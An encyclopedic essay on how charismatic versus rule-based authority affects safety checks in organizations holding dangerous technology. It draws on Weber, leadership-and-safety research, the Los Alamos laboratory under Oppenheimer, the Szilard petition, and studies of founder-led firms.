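# Charismatic and procedural authority in organizations that hold dangerous technology

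## What are charismatic and procedural authority, and what counts as a safety check?

Charismatic authority and procedural authority are two reasons people in an organization obey those who run it. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they believe that person has exceptional gifts. Under procedural authority, they obey enacted rules and the offices those rules create, whoever holds the office. The distinction comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who called the procedural kind "legal" or "rational" authority. It matters for safety when an organization holds dangerous technology, such as nuclear reactors, crewed spacecraft or the most capable AI models, because somebody there has to be able to tell the leader that a plan is unsafe, and sometimes to stop it. A common suspicion is that organizations built around an admired founder respond worse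 to such challenges than those built on rules and offices. Testing that suspicion requires defining the terms first, because everyday talk about founders confuses several different things.

### Weber's three types of authority

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor will carry out his own will despite resistance, on whatever basis. Authority, a narrower concept, exists where a given group of people will probably obey a given command and believe to some degree that the person giving it has the right to do so. Weber knew that people also obey from habit, affection, self-interest or helplessness, but he thought those motives too unreliable to hold an organization together. He observed that every system of authority also tries to cultivate a belief in its own legitimacy. His three types of authority differ in what that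 belief is about.

Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of custom. Subjects owe loyalty to the person who holds power by custom. Custom also limits what that person may command, but leaves some room for favour and whim. Talcott Parsons (1947), in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, noted that nobody can openly make a new law under this type of authority, so innovators present their laws as old ones that had fallen into disuse. Companies that build new technology have little such custom to rely on, and for them the relevant contrast is between the other two types.

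Procedural authority rests on a belief in enacted rules. Subordinates owe obedience to the impersonal order, and to a superior only within the limits the rules set for the superior's office. The chapter on authority in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* describes the purest form of such an order, bureaucracy. Each office has a defined sphere of competence. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and subordinates with a grievance may appeal upwards. Officials qualify by technical training, draw fixed salaries and own neither their posts nor the equipment they work with. They put decisions in writing, even those they first reach orally. Written records and the right of appeal are useful for safety because an investigator can later find a written warning, and a subordinate can take a warning past a superior who dislikes it.

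Weber rated bureaucracy above every other form of administration for precision and reliability. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia article on his model, argues against treating that rating as a recommendation, for hazardous work or otherwise. The model comes from a work of historical scholarship, critics have disputed its empirical accuracy, and it offers no guideline for designing organizations today.

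Weber defined charisma as a quality for which people set an individual apart and treat him as endowed with superhuman or at least exceptional powers. It does not matter whether the powers are real. Weber included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith may have been a deliberate swindler. Charisma is valid because followers recognize it, although the leader considers recognition their duty and regards those who resist or ignore him as delinquents. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues from a close reading of Weber that charismatic authority is a social status that derives more from the followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism. If so, a biographer's portrait of a forceful founder is weak evidence of charismatic authority. The conduct of subordinates is better evidence, especially what they do when the founder is wrong.

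Followers continue to recognize a charismatic leader only if they see proof of his gift, originally in the form of miracles. A leader who fails for long, especially one who stops benefiting his followers, is likely to lose his authority. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who could be forced to do public penance or even abdicate after droughts, floods or lost wars. When the organization holds dangerous technology, this dependence on success could help or harm safety. A leader whose standing would not survive a disaster has a strong reason to listen to warnings. But serious accidents are rare, so a reckless programme may succeed many times before one happens, and each success strengthens followers' belief in the leader's gift and makes those who objected look timid.

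Charisma is also, in Weber's phrase, "foreign to all rules". In the pure type there are no careers, appointments or defined spheres of competence; the leader calls people to a task and steps in when he finds them inadequate to it. A safety rule that binds the leader implies that something ranks above his judgement, which is incompatible with pure charisma. This is the theoretical basis for the suspicion about founders. On Weber's account, a charismatic leader cannot see someone who contradicts him as a legitimate objector. That person is either failing in a duty or making a rival claim to lead, and only one of two rival claimants can be right.

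Weber's three types of authority are ideal types, which he deliberately sharpened to compare untidy cases. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he calls groups that belong to only one type very exceptional. Napoleon's charismatic rule gave rise to the strictest kind of bureaucracy. The person at the top of a bureaucracy is never quite an official, and Weber thought that a capitalist entrepreneur possesses his position as definitely as a monarch does. Even a lawful government depends on charisma in a negative sense, because persistent and striking failure can ruin it. Barisione's *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber* shows that large parts of Weber's writing place charisma in institutions and roles, so an agency or a laboratory might attract the deference that people usually associate with a founder. Personal rule also tends to harden over time into offices or inherited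 rank, a change that Weber called routinization.

Charisma is also hard to measure. According to *Charisma* (2016), a review of the research, scholars have studied the concept intensely and still do not understand it well. A workable test is to watch what subordinates do when the leader's wish conflicts with a standing rule. If they follow the leader because they trust his judgement above the rule, his authority is to that extent charismatic. If they follow the rule and expect the leader to do the same, it is procedural. If they follow him only because he can dismiss them, they are obeying power, and neither label fits.

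### Founder, charisma and control

Talk of "founder power" merges three separate facts about a person. Whether someone founded a company is a matter of history. Charisma is a matter of what other people believe. Control is a matter of law, namely who can decide shareholder votes or choose the directors. (A founder-led firm is simply one whose founder is its chief executive, with or without the other two.)

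Founder status, charisma and control can each occur alone. An engineer who starts a company, sells the shares and stays on as an unremarkable head of research is a founder with neither charisma nor control. Lee Iacocca, a hired chief executive who joined Chrysler half a century after its founding, had only charisma. Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO*, an article on the work of the management scholar Rakesh Khurana, notes that there was talk of drafting Iacocca for president, while most people forgot the $2 billion federally guaranteed loan and the union concessions behind the company's rescue. An heir who inherits most of the votes in a family firm has only control, just as a hereditary monarch, on Weber's account, may have no personal charisma.

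The distinction between charisma, control and having founded the company matters because the three would weaken a safety check in different ways. Subordinates of a charismatic leader may never raise a concern, while a board may be unable to remove a leader who has control, even after everyone has stopped believing in them. Having founded the company may have neither effect, although a founder will often have picked the first staff and written the first rules. A study that counts founders therefore measures charisma only loosely, and one that counts voting shares hardly measures it at all.

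### Sorting the checks

A safety check is any person, body or procedure meant to find a danger, report it, or delay or stop an action because of it. Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* lists many bodies that limit rulers. This list offers a way to sort safety checks by what they can do, though Weber wrote nothing on safety engineering.

Some safety checks can only find a danger. Weber describes a counterpart, an agency that works alongside an administration and tests whether officials have kept to the rules. Other checks can also report to someone who is expected to listen, as an advisory council does. The ruler need not take the council's advice, but people may blame him for neglecting it if his policy fails. Some checks can delay an action, for instance until a review is complete. The strongest power is stop authority, the recognized power to halt an operation or a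 release on safety grounds without the leader's consent. The Roman tribunes, who could veto the acts of other magistrates, had something close to it. So did the agents of the German workers' and soldiers' councils after 9 November 1918, whose countersignature was required for the acts of the regular administration.

A check also depends on how secure the checker's position is. In an ordinary hierarchy, promotion depends on the judgement of superiors. Weber observed in *Bureaucracy* that a monarch surrounded by people hoping for advancement can easily replace an inconvenient official, and that, other things being equal, only officials with private means can afford to risk their posts. Judges are the classic exception, because they are given a right to their office to keep their conduct objective. Checkers can therefore be placed on a second scale, according to whether the leader can remove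 them at will, the leader needs the agreement of a board or similar body, or only an outsider can remove them. This scale should also take account of money. The Roman Senate formally only advised the magistrates, but it came to bind them, chiefly because it controlled finance.

The two scales are independent. A chief safety officer may have full authority to stop work but lose the job the day after using it, while an outside inspector whom nobody in the company can dismiss may have no power beyond writing a report. Formal descriptions of a check reveal little about how it works in practice. Weber judged a constitutional separation of powers by asking what would happen if the parties failed to reach the agreement that the constitution required. An English king who tried to rule without a budget would risk his crown, but a Prussian king before the revolution would not. A safety check can be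 judged the same way, by asking what happens after the checker refuses.

### Signs of resistance

Resistance shows in conduct, and five kinds of conduct leave traces that an outsider can look for. Each also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Trace it leaves | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a reviewer | An action that required review went ahead without it, or before it ended | The rules allowed an exception, and someone recorded the reason at the time |
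| Withholding information | The checker lacked facts that the leaders had | The same secrecy applied to everyone, for a reason unrelated to the check |
| Dismissing a critic | A person lost a post, or its duties, soon after objecting | Records from before the objection show poor performance |
| Abolishing a unit | A safety body closed and nobody inherited its powers | A merger preserved its staff, budget and powers |
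| Rewriting a rule | A limit loosened shortly before it would have applied | New evidence had already shown the danger to be smaller |

This conduct also occurs outside modern companies. According to Weber, the Emperor Maximilian had to create financial bodies to deal with the Turkish invasions, but then bypassed his officials, issuing orders and pledging securities for loans on a whim. The countersignature of 1918 lasted only until the regular German administration freed itself from it.

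A leader who hears an adviser's warning, answers it on the record and goes ahead has overruled the adviser but has not resisted the check, though the decision may be a grave mistake. An organization that never created any checks, or that staffed them with agreeable people, will show none of the five signs. The absence of these signs therefore counts in a leader's favour only if a check with some real power has disagreed with him at some point.

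### The question and its rivals

The first hypothesis is that, when the danger and the strength of the checks are similar, organizations whose members obey a leader for exceptional gifts show more frequent or more serious signs of resistance than organizations whose members obey rules and offices. This hypothesis follows from the reasons already drawn from Weber.

A rival hypothesis is that both types of authority resist safety checks, charismatic leaders by dismissing critics and bureaucracies by losing track of written criticism. Much of the support comes from Weber, who wrote that a bureaucracy tends to hide its knowledge and actions from criticism as well as it can, and prefers a poorly informed parliament. It can also defeat an instruction by ignoring it, as Frederick the Great's officials did with his angry decrees on the abolition of serfdom, which they treated as the passing ideas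 of an amateur. Committees weigh decisions more thoroughly than a single head does, but they divide responsibility, and in large committees it almost disappears. Rules need not always have this effect, since high-reliability organizations run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

The other rival hypothesis is that competition or money explains resistance better than authority does. Competition rewards speed, and Weber thought the need for fast, clear decisions had pushed deliberating bodies out of modern administration. It also gives firms a respectable reason for secrecy, since they have information to protect from competitors. As for money, Weber held that a staff's solidarity with its chief is greatest where both their standing and their livelihood depend on his keeping his position, which could be as true of an uncharismatic chief executive as of a prophet.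 If this hypothesis is correct, a founder racing a competitor and a civil servant facing a launch deadline would treat a safety reviewer in much the same way.

These explanations are hard to separate by comparing organizations, because a young firm in a fast-moving market may have an adored founder, fierce rivals and little cash at the same time. Changes within a single organization are better evidence. If charisma is the cause, resistance should fall when an ordinary successor replaces an admired leader and the market stays the same. If the two types of authority differ only in the form resistance takes, the same succession should lead to fewer sackings and more missing documents, but about as much resistance overall. If competition or a shortage of money is the cause, checks that held for years should give way once a rival catches up or funds run low, even without a change of leader.

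## How does admiration for a leader affect who speaks up?

Weber explained why a charismatic leader might treat a critic as a rival. But a safety check can fail before anyone criticizes the leader, because the people who know about a danger keep it to themselves. Admiration could cause this silence in several ways. An admired leader attracts recruits who already believe in him. They hold back in his presence, come to see open disagreement as disloyal, and take his past successes as proof of his judgement. Less impressed colleagues eventually leave, so the remaining staff are even more admiring. There is also a respectable case that an admired leader can have the opposite effect, by persuading people to care about safety and protecting those who raise awkward points. Psychologists have studied parts of both accounts, and both fit the history of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory where J. Robert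 Oppenheimer directed the design of the first atomic bombs.

### Holding back

In July 2008 Jochen Menges, a German-born leadership researcher, heard presidential candidate Barack Obama address 200,000 people in Berlin. Menges felt moved and expected the crowd to look moved too, but people looked "frozen", he told the interviewer for TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017). The experience led to three studies, which Menges, Kilduff and colleagues published as *The awestruck effect* (2015). According to the University of Cambridge, several hundred people at universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland took part.

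In one study, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general, then watched a film clip of a couple reuniting or a couple losing a friend while a camera recorded their faces. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion at either clip. In another study, students imagined that they had worked for six months under a boss. The researchers described the boss as charismatic, uncharismatic, considerate towards individuals or inconsiderate towards them, without using any of those words. In the story, the student presented a demanding, months-long project to senior managers, who either invited the student to a workshop or withdrew their support. The students then filled in a questionnaire on how far they suppressed their emotions. Those with a charismatic boss reported more suppression, whether the project had gone well or badly. Bosses who were considerate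 towards individuals tended to have the opposite effect.

People can hide their feelings without hiding facts, as when an engineer reports a cracked valve with a blank face. Menges links the two by arguing that people who are busy keeping their composure have less attention left to scrutinise what the leader tells them, so they may endorse it too easily. This is an inference from other research on suppression, and the students in these experiments knew of no danger and had no job to lose. The results also do not suggest that charisma stops bad news in particular, since the students showed the same restraint whether they succeeded or failed in the imaginary job.

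The experiments do support the narrower point that a charismatic leader learns less than other leaders from watching people's faces, and that one who relies on sensing unease in a meeting will do worse the more the people there admire him. The remedy Menges proposed, in Cambridge's account, fits this reading. He suggested that leaders can use charisma on the podium but should ask people for their advice when they step down from it.

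### Loyalty and past success

*The Power and Peril of Awe in Leadership*, by McGuire, McAllister and colleagues, offers a theory that may explain why an awestruck follower would regard disagreement as disloyal. In this theory, awe makes people feel smaller and care more about something larger than themselves. What that larger thing is depends on how the leader sees himself. If he sees himself mainly as an independent person, followers come to identify with him and hero-worship him. If he sees himself mainly as a member of the group, they favour the group. If he feels connected to humanity at large, they become readier to help anyone. A leader who believes that one side's gain must be another side's loss strengthens followers' attachment to himself or the group and weakens their attachment to humanity at large.

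The theory implies that when followers worship the leader, a colleague who contradicts him seems to be attacking what they value most. When they identify with the group, they might tolerate an internal critic but resent an outside inspector. When they identify with humanity, they see someone who objects on behalf of the public as serving the common cause. If this is right, awe does not always silence people, and a leader who constantly describes competitors as enemies makes silence more likely. McGuire and colleagues propose this as a framework for research and report no test of it.

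They also list exceptional performance among the conduct that inspires awe. A record of success is evidence of ability, but it is poor evidence about accidents too rare to have happened yet. Leaders can also mistake their own success for evidence that such accidents are unlikely. Claims Journal's *CEOs Who Experience Natural Disasters Are More Likely to Lead Safer Workplaces* (2026) cites earlier research that identified overconfidence as one of the traits of chief executives that can undermine workplace safety.

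### When an inspiring leader helps

Most research on how admiration for a leader might encourage people to speak up concerns transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire subordinates to pursue the organization's goals and to develop as people. Psychologists contrast it with transactional leadership, in which leaders identify tasks and set clear expectations. *Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2013) compared the two styles in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. Active transactional leadership was important for compliance with safety rules. Transformational leadership was associated mainly with participation, which covers safety efforts beyond what the rules require, such as suggesting an improvement. Speaking up is a form of participation, so this is evidence that inspiring leaders encourage it.

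Clarke also found that employees' perception of the safety climate, roughly how much the organization values safety relative to its other aims, explained all of the effect on participation and part of the effect on compliance. So inspiring leaders got more participation because their staff believed that safety mattered. There is no reason to expect the same from a leader who mainly inspires people to meet a launch date.

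A larger and newer analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022), is less favourable. It combined 194 samples, totalling 104,364 people, and compared five kinds of leadership on seven measures of safety. Task-oriented leadership mattered most, followed by leadership focused on relationships. The category that includes transformational leadership, the model workplace safety researchers have studied most, did not come first on any measure. Lyubykh and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so studies with weak results may be missing from the literature. Having the same people describe both their leader and their own behaviour can also distort results, because someone who likes the boss may rate everything highly.

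Weber's charisma depends on what followers believe about a person, whereas transformational leadership is a style of management, which researchers usually measure by asking subordinates to rate their boss. A middle-ranking official in a strict bureaucracy could score highly without anyone thinking him extraordinary. The style includes charisma, but also encouraging people to question assumptions and attending to their individual needs. Menges and colleagues found that charisma and individual consideration had opposite effects on what followers express, so charisma may contribute little to a better safety record under transformational leaders.

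Some of the results may also be circular. McGuire and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, point out that leadership research often defines a style partly by its effects. If a leader counts as "intellectually stimulating" only when his staff think for themselves, the definition already implies that the staff of stimulating leaders will make more suggestions.

### Chief executives and injuries

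Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, examined how chief executives' commitment to safety relates to frontline injuries. They surveyed 229 members of top management teams, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees in 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Different groups described different levels of management, which avoids some of the problems with single-source surveys. Where senior managers reported that the chief executive put safety first, supervisors tended to report a strong commitment to safety across top management. Frontline employees in those organizations reported more support for safety from their supervisors, and employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries. If these links are causal, chief executives affect injuries only indirectly, through the managers between them and frontline employees.

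Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, argue that this result challenges the "romance of leadership", the belief that a leader's charisma directly decides an organization's fortunes. That goes further than the data, since the survey measured ethical leadership and commitment to safety but not charisma. A different result bears more closely on the contrast between persons and procedures. Tucker (2016), in *Leading to Safety*, a report on the wider project, found that in organizations that made safety part of senior managers' performance reviews, top managers supported safety strongly even when the chief executive scored low on ethical leadership, so the review rule made up for the chief executive's shortcomings.

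Tucker had surveys from two consecutive years for some of the organizations, and could compare what senior managers reported in the first year with what frontline employees reported in the second. The figures below are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| What senior managers reported in year one | Employees' safety suggestions and initiative, year two | Employees' compliance with safety rules, year two | Injuries causing lost work time, year two |
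|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive leads ethically | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Chief executive is committed to safety | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Performance reviews of senior managers cover safety | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.42 |

A chief executive's general reputation for fairness and integrity predicted almost nothing a year later. Visible commitment to safety predicted whether employees would make suggestions, and the rule about performance reviews predicted this equally well. But the comparison covers only 23 to 31 organizations, all of which had volunteered, and the figure of −0.35 is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

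In Tucker's surveys, employees also reported stronger intentions to leave where senior managers thought the chief executive was weakly committed to safety (a correlation of −0.42 in a sample of up to 65 organizations). If the employees who care most about safety are the ones who leave, a careless leader would gradually lose the staff most likely to object. The surveys cannot show whether this happens, because the results are averages for whole organizations.

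All these studies concern ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. *A review of the literature on effective leadership behaviours for safety*, funded by HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, notes that little of the leadership literature deals with safety, particularly in industries where a single accident can be catastrophic. For those industries, some of the evidence has to come from history.

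### How the physicists made Oppenheimer a leader

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico was one site of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers commanded the whole project and chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, as the laboratory's scientific director. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) gathers what people who worked there said about him. Several physicists used the word "charisma", and one recalled becoming more intelligent in his presence.

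Hardly anyone had expected Oppenheimer to lead well. Before his appointment, one friend thought he could not run a hamburger stand. When the physicist Samuel Allison asked why an early staffing plan included no shipping clerks, Oppenheimer replied that they were not going to ship anything. When the experimental physicists John Manley and Robert Wilson pressed him to decide who would be in charge of what, he swore at them. They left frightened and decided to take more of the initiative themselves.

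Oppenheimer's colleagues also had to correct him about military rank. Groves wanted the senior scientists to become Army officers, and Oppenheimer agreed and got as far as taking the physical examination. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists he wanted for the project, were horrified and threatened to have nothing to do with it. Their main objection was that military rank would damage scientific communication, including the freedom to criticise a superior. Oppenheimer passed on the warning that many others would refuse to come, and Groves gave way. Bacher's letter of acceptance still included his resignation, effective on the day the laboratory came under military control, which never happened.

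Thorpe and Shapin call Oppenheimer's charisma an "interactional accomplishment". The scientists needed a champion against the Army, he was the only person in a position to be one, and they coached him until he filled the part. It follows that the most effective check on Oppenheimer came before the charisma. Rabi and Bacher opposed him when few of his staff had arrived and nobody had much reason to be in awe of him. They could also afford to refuse, because the project needed them more than they needed it. (The threat to leave can equally serve a leader, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's employees demanded the return of their dismissed chief executive.)

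Oppenheimer was a charismatic leader, but he did not fill early Los Alamos with believers. Emilio Segrè had known him at Berkeley before the war, thought the reverence of his students there ridiculous, and found him unfriendly except when he wanted Segrè for Los Alamos. The project needed scarce skills, so it could not hire only admirers. If anyone selected for agreement, it was Groves, whose biographer thinks Oppenheimer's willingness to put scientists in uniform may have decided his appointment. Oppenheimer's personality did not drive out Edward Condon, the best-known person to leave early. Condon, who was briefly the associate director, resigned in April 1943 and gave the project's obsession with secrecy as a reason.

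### Open discussion and its limits

The secrecy that Condon disliked was called compartmentalization, and it meant that each worker was to know only what the job required. Groves regarded this as central to security and thought it made people "stick to their knitting". It also makes work less safe, because someone who sees a single component cannot notice that it will not work with the others. In May 1943 the physicist Hans Bethe proposed a weekly Colloquium where the whole scientific staff would hear about and comment on all parts of the work. Thorpe and Shapin describe how Oppenheimer defended the idea to Groves on grounds of effectiveness, morale and, perhaps cleverly, security. Groves was disturbed when Oppenheimer used the first session to review the entire programme, but he settled for restricting who could attend and what they could discuss about other sites.

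Oppenheimer's standing with the scientists helped this kind of check in ways a written rule might not have. His office was open, and a young scientist remembered that anyone could sit on his desk and tell him how to improve something. When the Army's security officer complained that a junior soldier had sat on the officer's own desk, Oppenheimer answered that in this laboratory anybody could sit on anybody's desk. Nobody at Los Alamos was sure whether they were living in an army camp or a university, so junior people could learn which rules applied to them from a remark by the director.

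The Colloquium's openness had limits, because it admitted only staff with a scientific degree. This excluded most civilian technicians and most of the technically trained soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment. By May 1945 the Detachment made up roughly half of the laboratory's workforce of just over 2,200. The high-explosives programme relied on these soldiers for casting and testing, so many of the people closest to a physical danger could not attend the main forum for discussing the work. Those who did attend could report a fault, but the Colloquium had no power to make decisions or stop work. In a 1965 interview in the collection of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Manley described meetings of about 400 people as general information meetings, where people could bring out ideas, and said that smaller groups settled policy.

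In the smaller groups, Oppenheimer's gifts may have discouraged dissent. David Hawkins, a philosopher on the staff, recalled that Oppenheimer would listen patiently to a disagreement at the Governing Board and then summarise it so that no disagreement was left. Hawkins called this a kind of magical trick. The summary may have resolved the point or just made further argument seem tiresome, and a member of the board might not have known which. Oppenheimer also left the enforcement of schedules to others, including the Cowpuncher Committee. Thorpe and Shapin observe that the scientists blamed those enforcers for the pressure and continued to credit Oppenheimer with the free discussion.

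Most of this evidence comes from later recollections. Security rules forbade personal journals, and Thorpe and Shapin know of no wartime document that comments on Oppenheimer's personality. Every use of the word "charisma" dates from after the bomb had worked, and some of the praise comes from friends who were defending him after he lost his security clearance in 1954. People may have remembered him as more charismatic because the project succeeded. The dispute over military rank and the founding of the Colloquium are better documented, because letters and minutes from 1943 record them.

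### Szilard's petition

A different sort of objection reached Los Alamos in July 1945, when Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, was collecting signatures for a petition to President Truman. The final version, quoted in *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012), argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. It also warned that the first country to use the bomb might open "an era of devastation". The petition counts as a safety check because Szilard meant it to report a danger and delay an action, although the danger lay in using the bomb rather than building it. In his covering letter, Szilard (1945) reminded colleagues that many people blamed ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis. He wrote that Germans had risked their lives by protesting, while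 the scientists risked only displeasing those in charge.

Szilard asked his friend Edward Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos. In *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, Teller (1983) recalled that he was inclined to sign it but could not circulate it without asking Oppenheimer, both because Oppenheimer was the director and because Teller respected his opinion. Oppenheimer made some unflattering remarks about Szilard. He said that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that the leaders in Washington were wise people who would decide correctly. Teller was mainly relieved, and he did not circulate the petition.

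Teller learned only years later that Oppenheimer had just given political advice of his own. Oppenheimer sat with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton on a scientific panel that reported in June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the panel rejected a proposal from Chicago for a demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Secrecy may explain why Oppenheimer did not mention this to Teller, but he was still discouraging Teller from doing what he had recently done himself.

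Teller's memory of his own motives is not reliable. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) told Szilard that he was not really convinced by the objections, and that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to show people that another war would be fatal. Wellerstein cites the historian Robert Crease, who regards Teller's later claims to have opposed the bombing as a revision of history. But the letter is doubtful evidence too. Teller expected Oppenheimer to see it and sent him a copy with a note. In the note, he said he believed the letter agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least in the main points, and hoped Oppenheimer would find it correct to send. People who want the approval of someone they admire may well exaggerate how far they agree with him. It is therefore uncertain whether Oppenheimer changed Teller's mind or only confirmed it. According to both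 the note and the memoir, though, Teller sought approval on a question of conscience from the man whose advice the petition challenged.

In a recording for Web of Stories, Teller later said he should perhaps have told Oppenheimer that, even if scientists had no business deciding how to use the bomb, it was their business to present the alternatives, including how effectively they could demonstrate it. His silence may have had practical consequences. Wellerstein notes that the project put no technical effort into working out how the bomb might end the war without bloodshed. Oppenheimer might not have changed the outcome anyway. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at ‘father of atomic bomb’*, Shapin said that Oppenheimer did little or nothing to help the scientists who wanted a demonstration, but also that he had no significant political power.

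Oppenheimer protected dissent about how to build the bomb but discouraged dissent about the purpose of the work. The physicists valued him for stopping the Army from interfering with scientific argument. Technical objections fell within that role and also helped him succeed. The petition questioned that purpose, contradicted advice he had already given and went over his head to the President. On this evidence, a leader's charisma does more to help checks that improve his project than checks that might stop it or carry a warning past him. This is a single case, and Teller deferred to Oppenheimer's position as director as well as to him personally, so the two kinds of authority are hard to separate.

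Groves's rules also worked against the petition. At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, many people were willing to sign before the military authorities halted it because, they said, it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Groves insisted that Szilard send the petition through official channels, then held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. But these methods left a record, since the officers at Oak Ridge gave a reason for their ban and the signatures survived the delay. The chemist Lilli Hornig, who heard about the petition at Los Alamos, told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that she thought it was a good idea but assumed the military had already made up its mind. Oppenheimer had no need to forbid anything there, so nobody knows how many of her colleagues would have signed.

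## What do studies of founder-led firms show?

Los Alamos is a single case, and founders are easier to count across thousands of organizations than admired leaders are. Most of the statistical evidence therefore compares founder-led firms with others, although a founder may have neither charisma nor control. The evidence is mixed. Founder-led firms tend to have weaker formal procedures, and founders are more likely than other chief executives to keep their jobs after an accounting scandal. But among large American companies, those led by founders face fewer shareholder lawsuits and have fewer recorded environmental violations.

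### Procedures inside the firm

*Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) makes the widest comparison, using World Management Survey data on 13,436 manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees in 32 countries. In 2,459 of these firms, the founder was chief executive and also owned more than a quarter of the shares, so the study measures founder status and ownership together.

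The survey scores 18 management practices from 1 to 5. Interviewers ask a plant manager open questions, such as how the plant monitors production, and ask for examples until they can choose a score. The manager does not know the answers are being scored, and the interviewer knows nothing about the firm's results.

Many of the 18 practices are procedures in Weber's sense. On performance tracking, a firm scores 1 if it tracks haphazardly and leaves some processes out, and 5 if it tracks continuously and shows the results to all staff. Other questions cover how firms document processes and follow up after reviews, and a safety inspector depends on both. But none of the questions are about hazards. A firm also scores higher for setting demanding targets and removing persistent poor performers, so it could raise its score by driving its staff harder.

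Founder-led firms averaged 2.52 and the rest averaged 2.95. No other type of ownership scored lower, including family firms run by a relative of the founder. The gap was twice as large for monitoring and targets as for managing people. Much of the overall gap reflects the kind of firm that founders run, and it shrinks as founder-led firms are compared with more similar firms. The gaps below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary across firms.

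| What the comparison holds constant | Gap between founder-led and other firms |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.41 |
| Also industry and number of employees | 0.25 |
| Also age of the firm | 0.27 |
| Also share of graduates, and whether the firm is a multinational | 0.16 |
| Also details of the interview | 0.14 |

About a third of the original gap remains after all these adjustments. Founder-led firms seem to have less formal procedure than similar firms, but the difference is modest.

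Better evidence comes from firms surveyed more than once. Between surveys, 167 founder-led firms and 738 other firms changed their type of ownership. The formerly founder-led firms improved by about 0.17 points more than the others on the five-point scale. Firms that stayed founder-led did not improve, so age alone does not explain the change. The largest gains came where the founder remained the main owner but an outside manager became chief executive. This suggests that founders hold procedure back by running the firm rather than by owning it. However, the firms that changed ownership were not a random sample. Founder-led firms were more likely to change if they were older or belonged to multinationals, and a buyer may choose a firm because it is ready to improve.

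Founder-led firms use fewer of the practices that raise sales, and Bennett and colleagues found no sign that founders make up for this with charisma, connections or drive. If they did, procedures should matter less to performance in founder-led firms, and the researchers saw no evidence of that. Ignorance explains part of the gap in practices. Plant managers in founder-led firms rated their firm's management above its actual score 22% of the time, against 11% elsewhere. They were asked to leave themselves out of the rating, so vanity is an unlikely cause.

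Founders may also dislike standard procedures, which make a chief executive easier to replace, and formal rules on hiring and promotion, which make it harder to reward friends and relatives. In countries with strong family values, founder-led firms scored lower on managing people but not on monitoring or targets. This link was significant only in industries that need little outside capital, where founders have less need to satisfy investors. The evidence is indirect because it measures a country's values rather than founders' motives, but it fits the idea that some founders avoid rules because the rules would bind them.

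### Who loses their job after an accounting failure

An accounting scandal tests whether anyone can hold a founder to account. Leone and Liu (2010), in *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms*, studied 96 newly public firms that disclosed irregularities, along with a control sample of similar firms. At the firms with irregularities, 29% of founder chief executives lost their posts, compared with 49% of other chief executives.

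With so few firms, that 20-point gap is imprecise. Summaries of the study do not say how many of the 96 had founders in charge, but the total is enough to set a lower limit on the uncertainty. If n₁ firms had founders and n₂ did not, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / n₁ + 0.49 × 0.51 / n₂)

If founders ran 48 of the 96 firms, the margin would be about 19 points, and no other split would make it noticeably smaller. At best, then, the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from 1 to 39 points. The interval excludes zero only if founders ran between about 32 and 60 of the firms. If they ran only 24, for example, the margin would exceed 21 points and the data would also be compatible with no gap. This calculation uses the raw percentages and ignores the study's adjustments for other differences between firms, but it shows that the study is better evidence that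 founders have an advantage than of how large the advantage is.

Finance chiefs had the opposite experience. Leone told the trade magazine CFO that about 65% of them usually leave around an irregularity, but more than 80% do so when the chief executive is a founder. The contrast is sharpest where the chief executive survived. In those firms, according to Going Concern's *Study*, a trade-press account of the research, 18% of finance chiefs stayed under a founder and 46% under a non-founder. (The figures for departures in CFO, about 60% and 30%, are consistent with this if they are shares of all the firms in each group.)

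Leone and Liu's findings suggest that boards of founder-led firms used some dismissed finance chiefs as scapegoats. Finance chiefs dismissed by founder-led firms were less likely than those dismissed by other firms to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and more likely to find another job. Leone and Liu also tested whether founders knew less about accounting and therefore relied more on their finance chiefs, which might have justified the dismissals. Accounting expertise explained none of the difference between founder-led and other firms.

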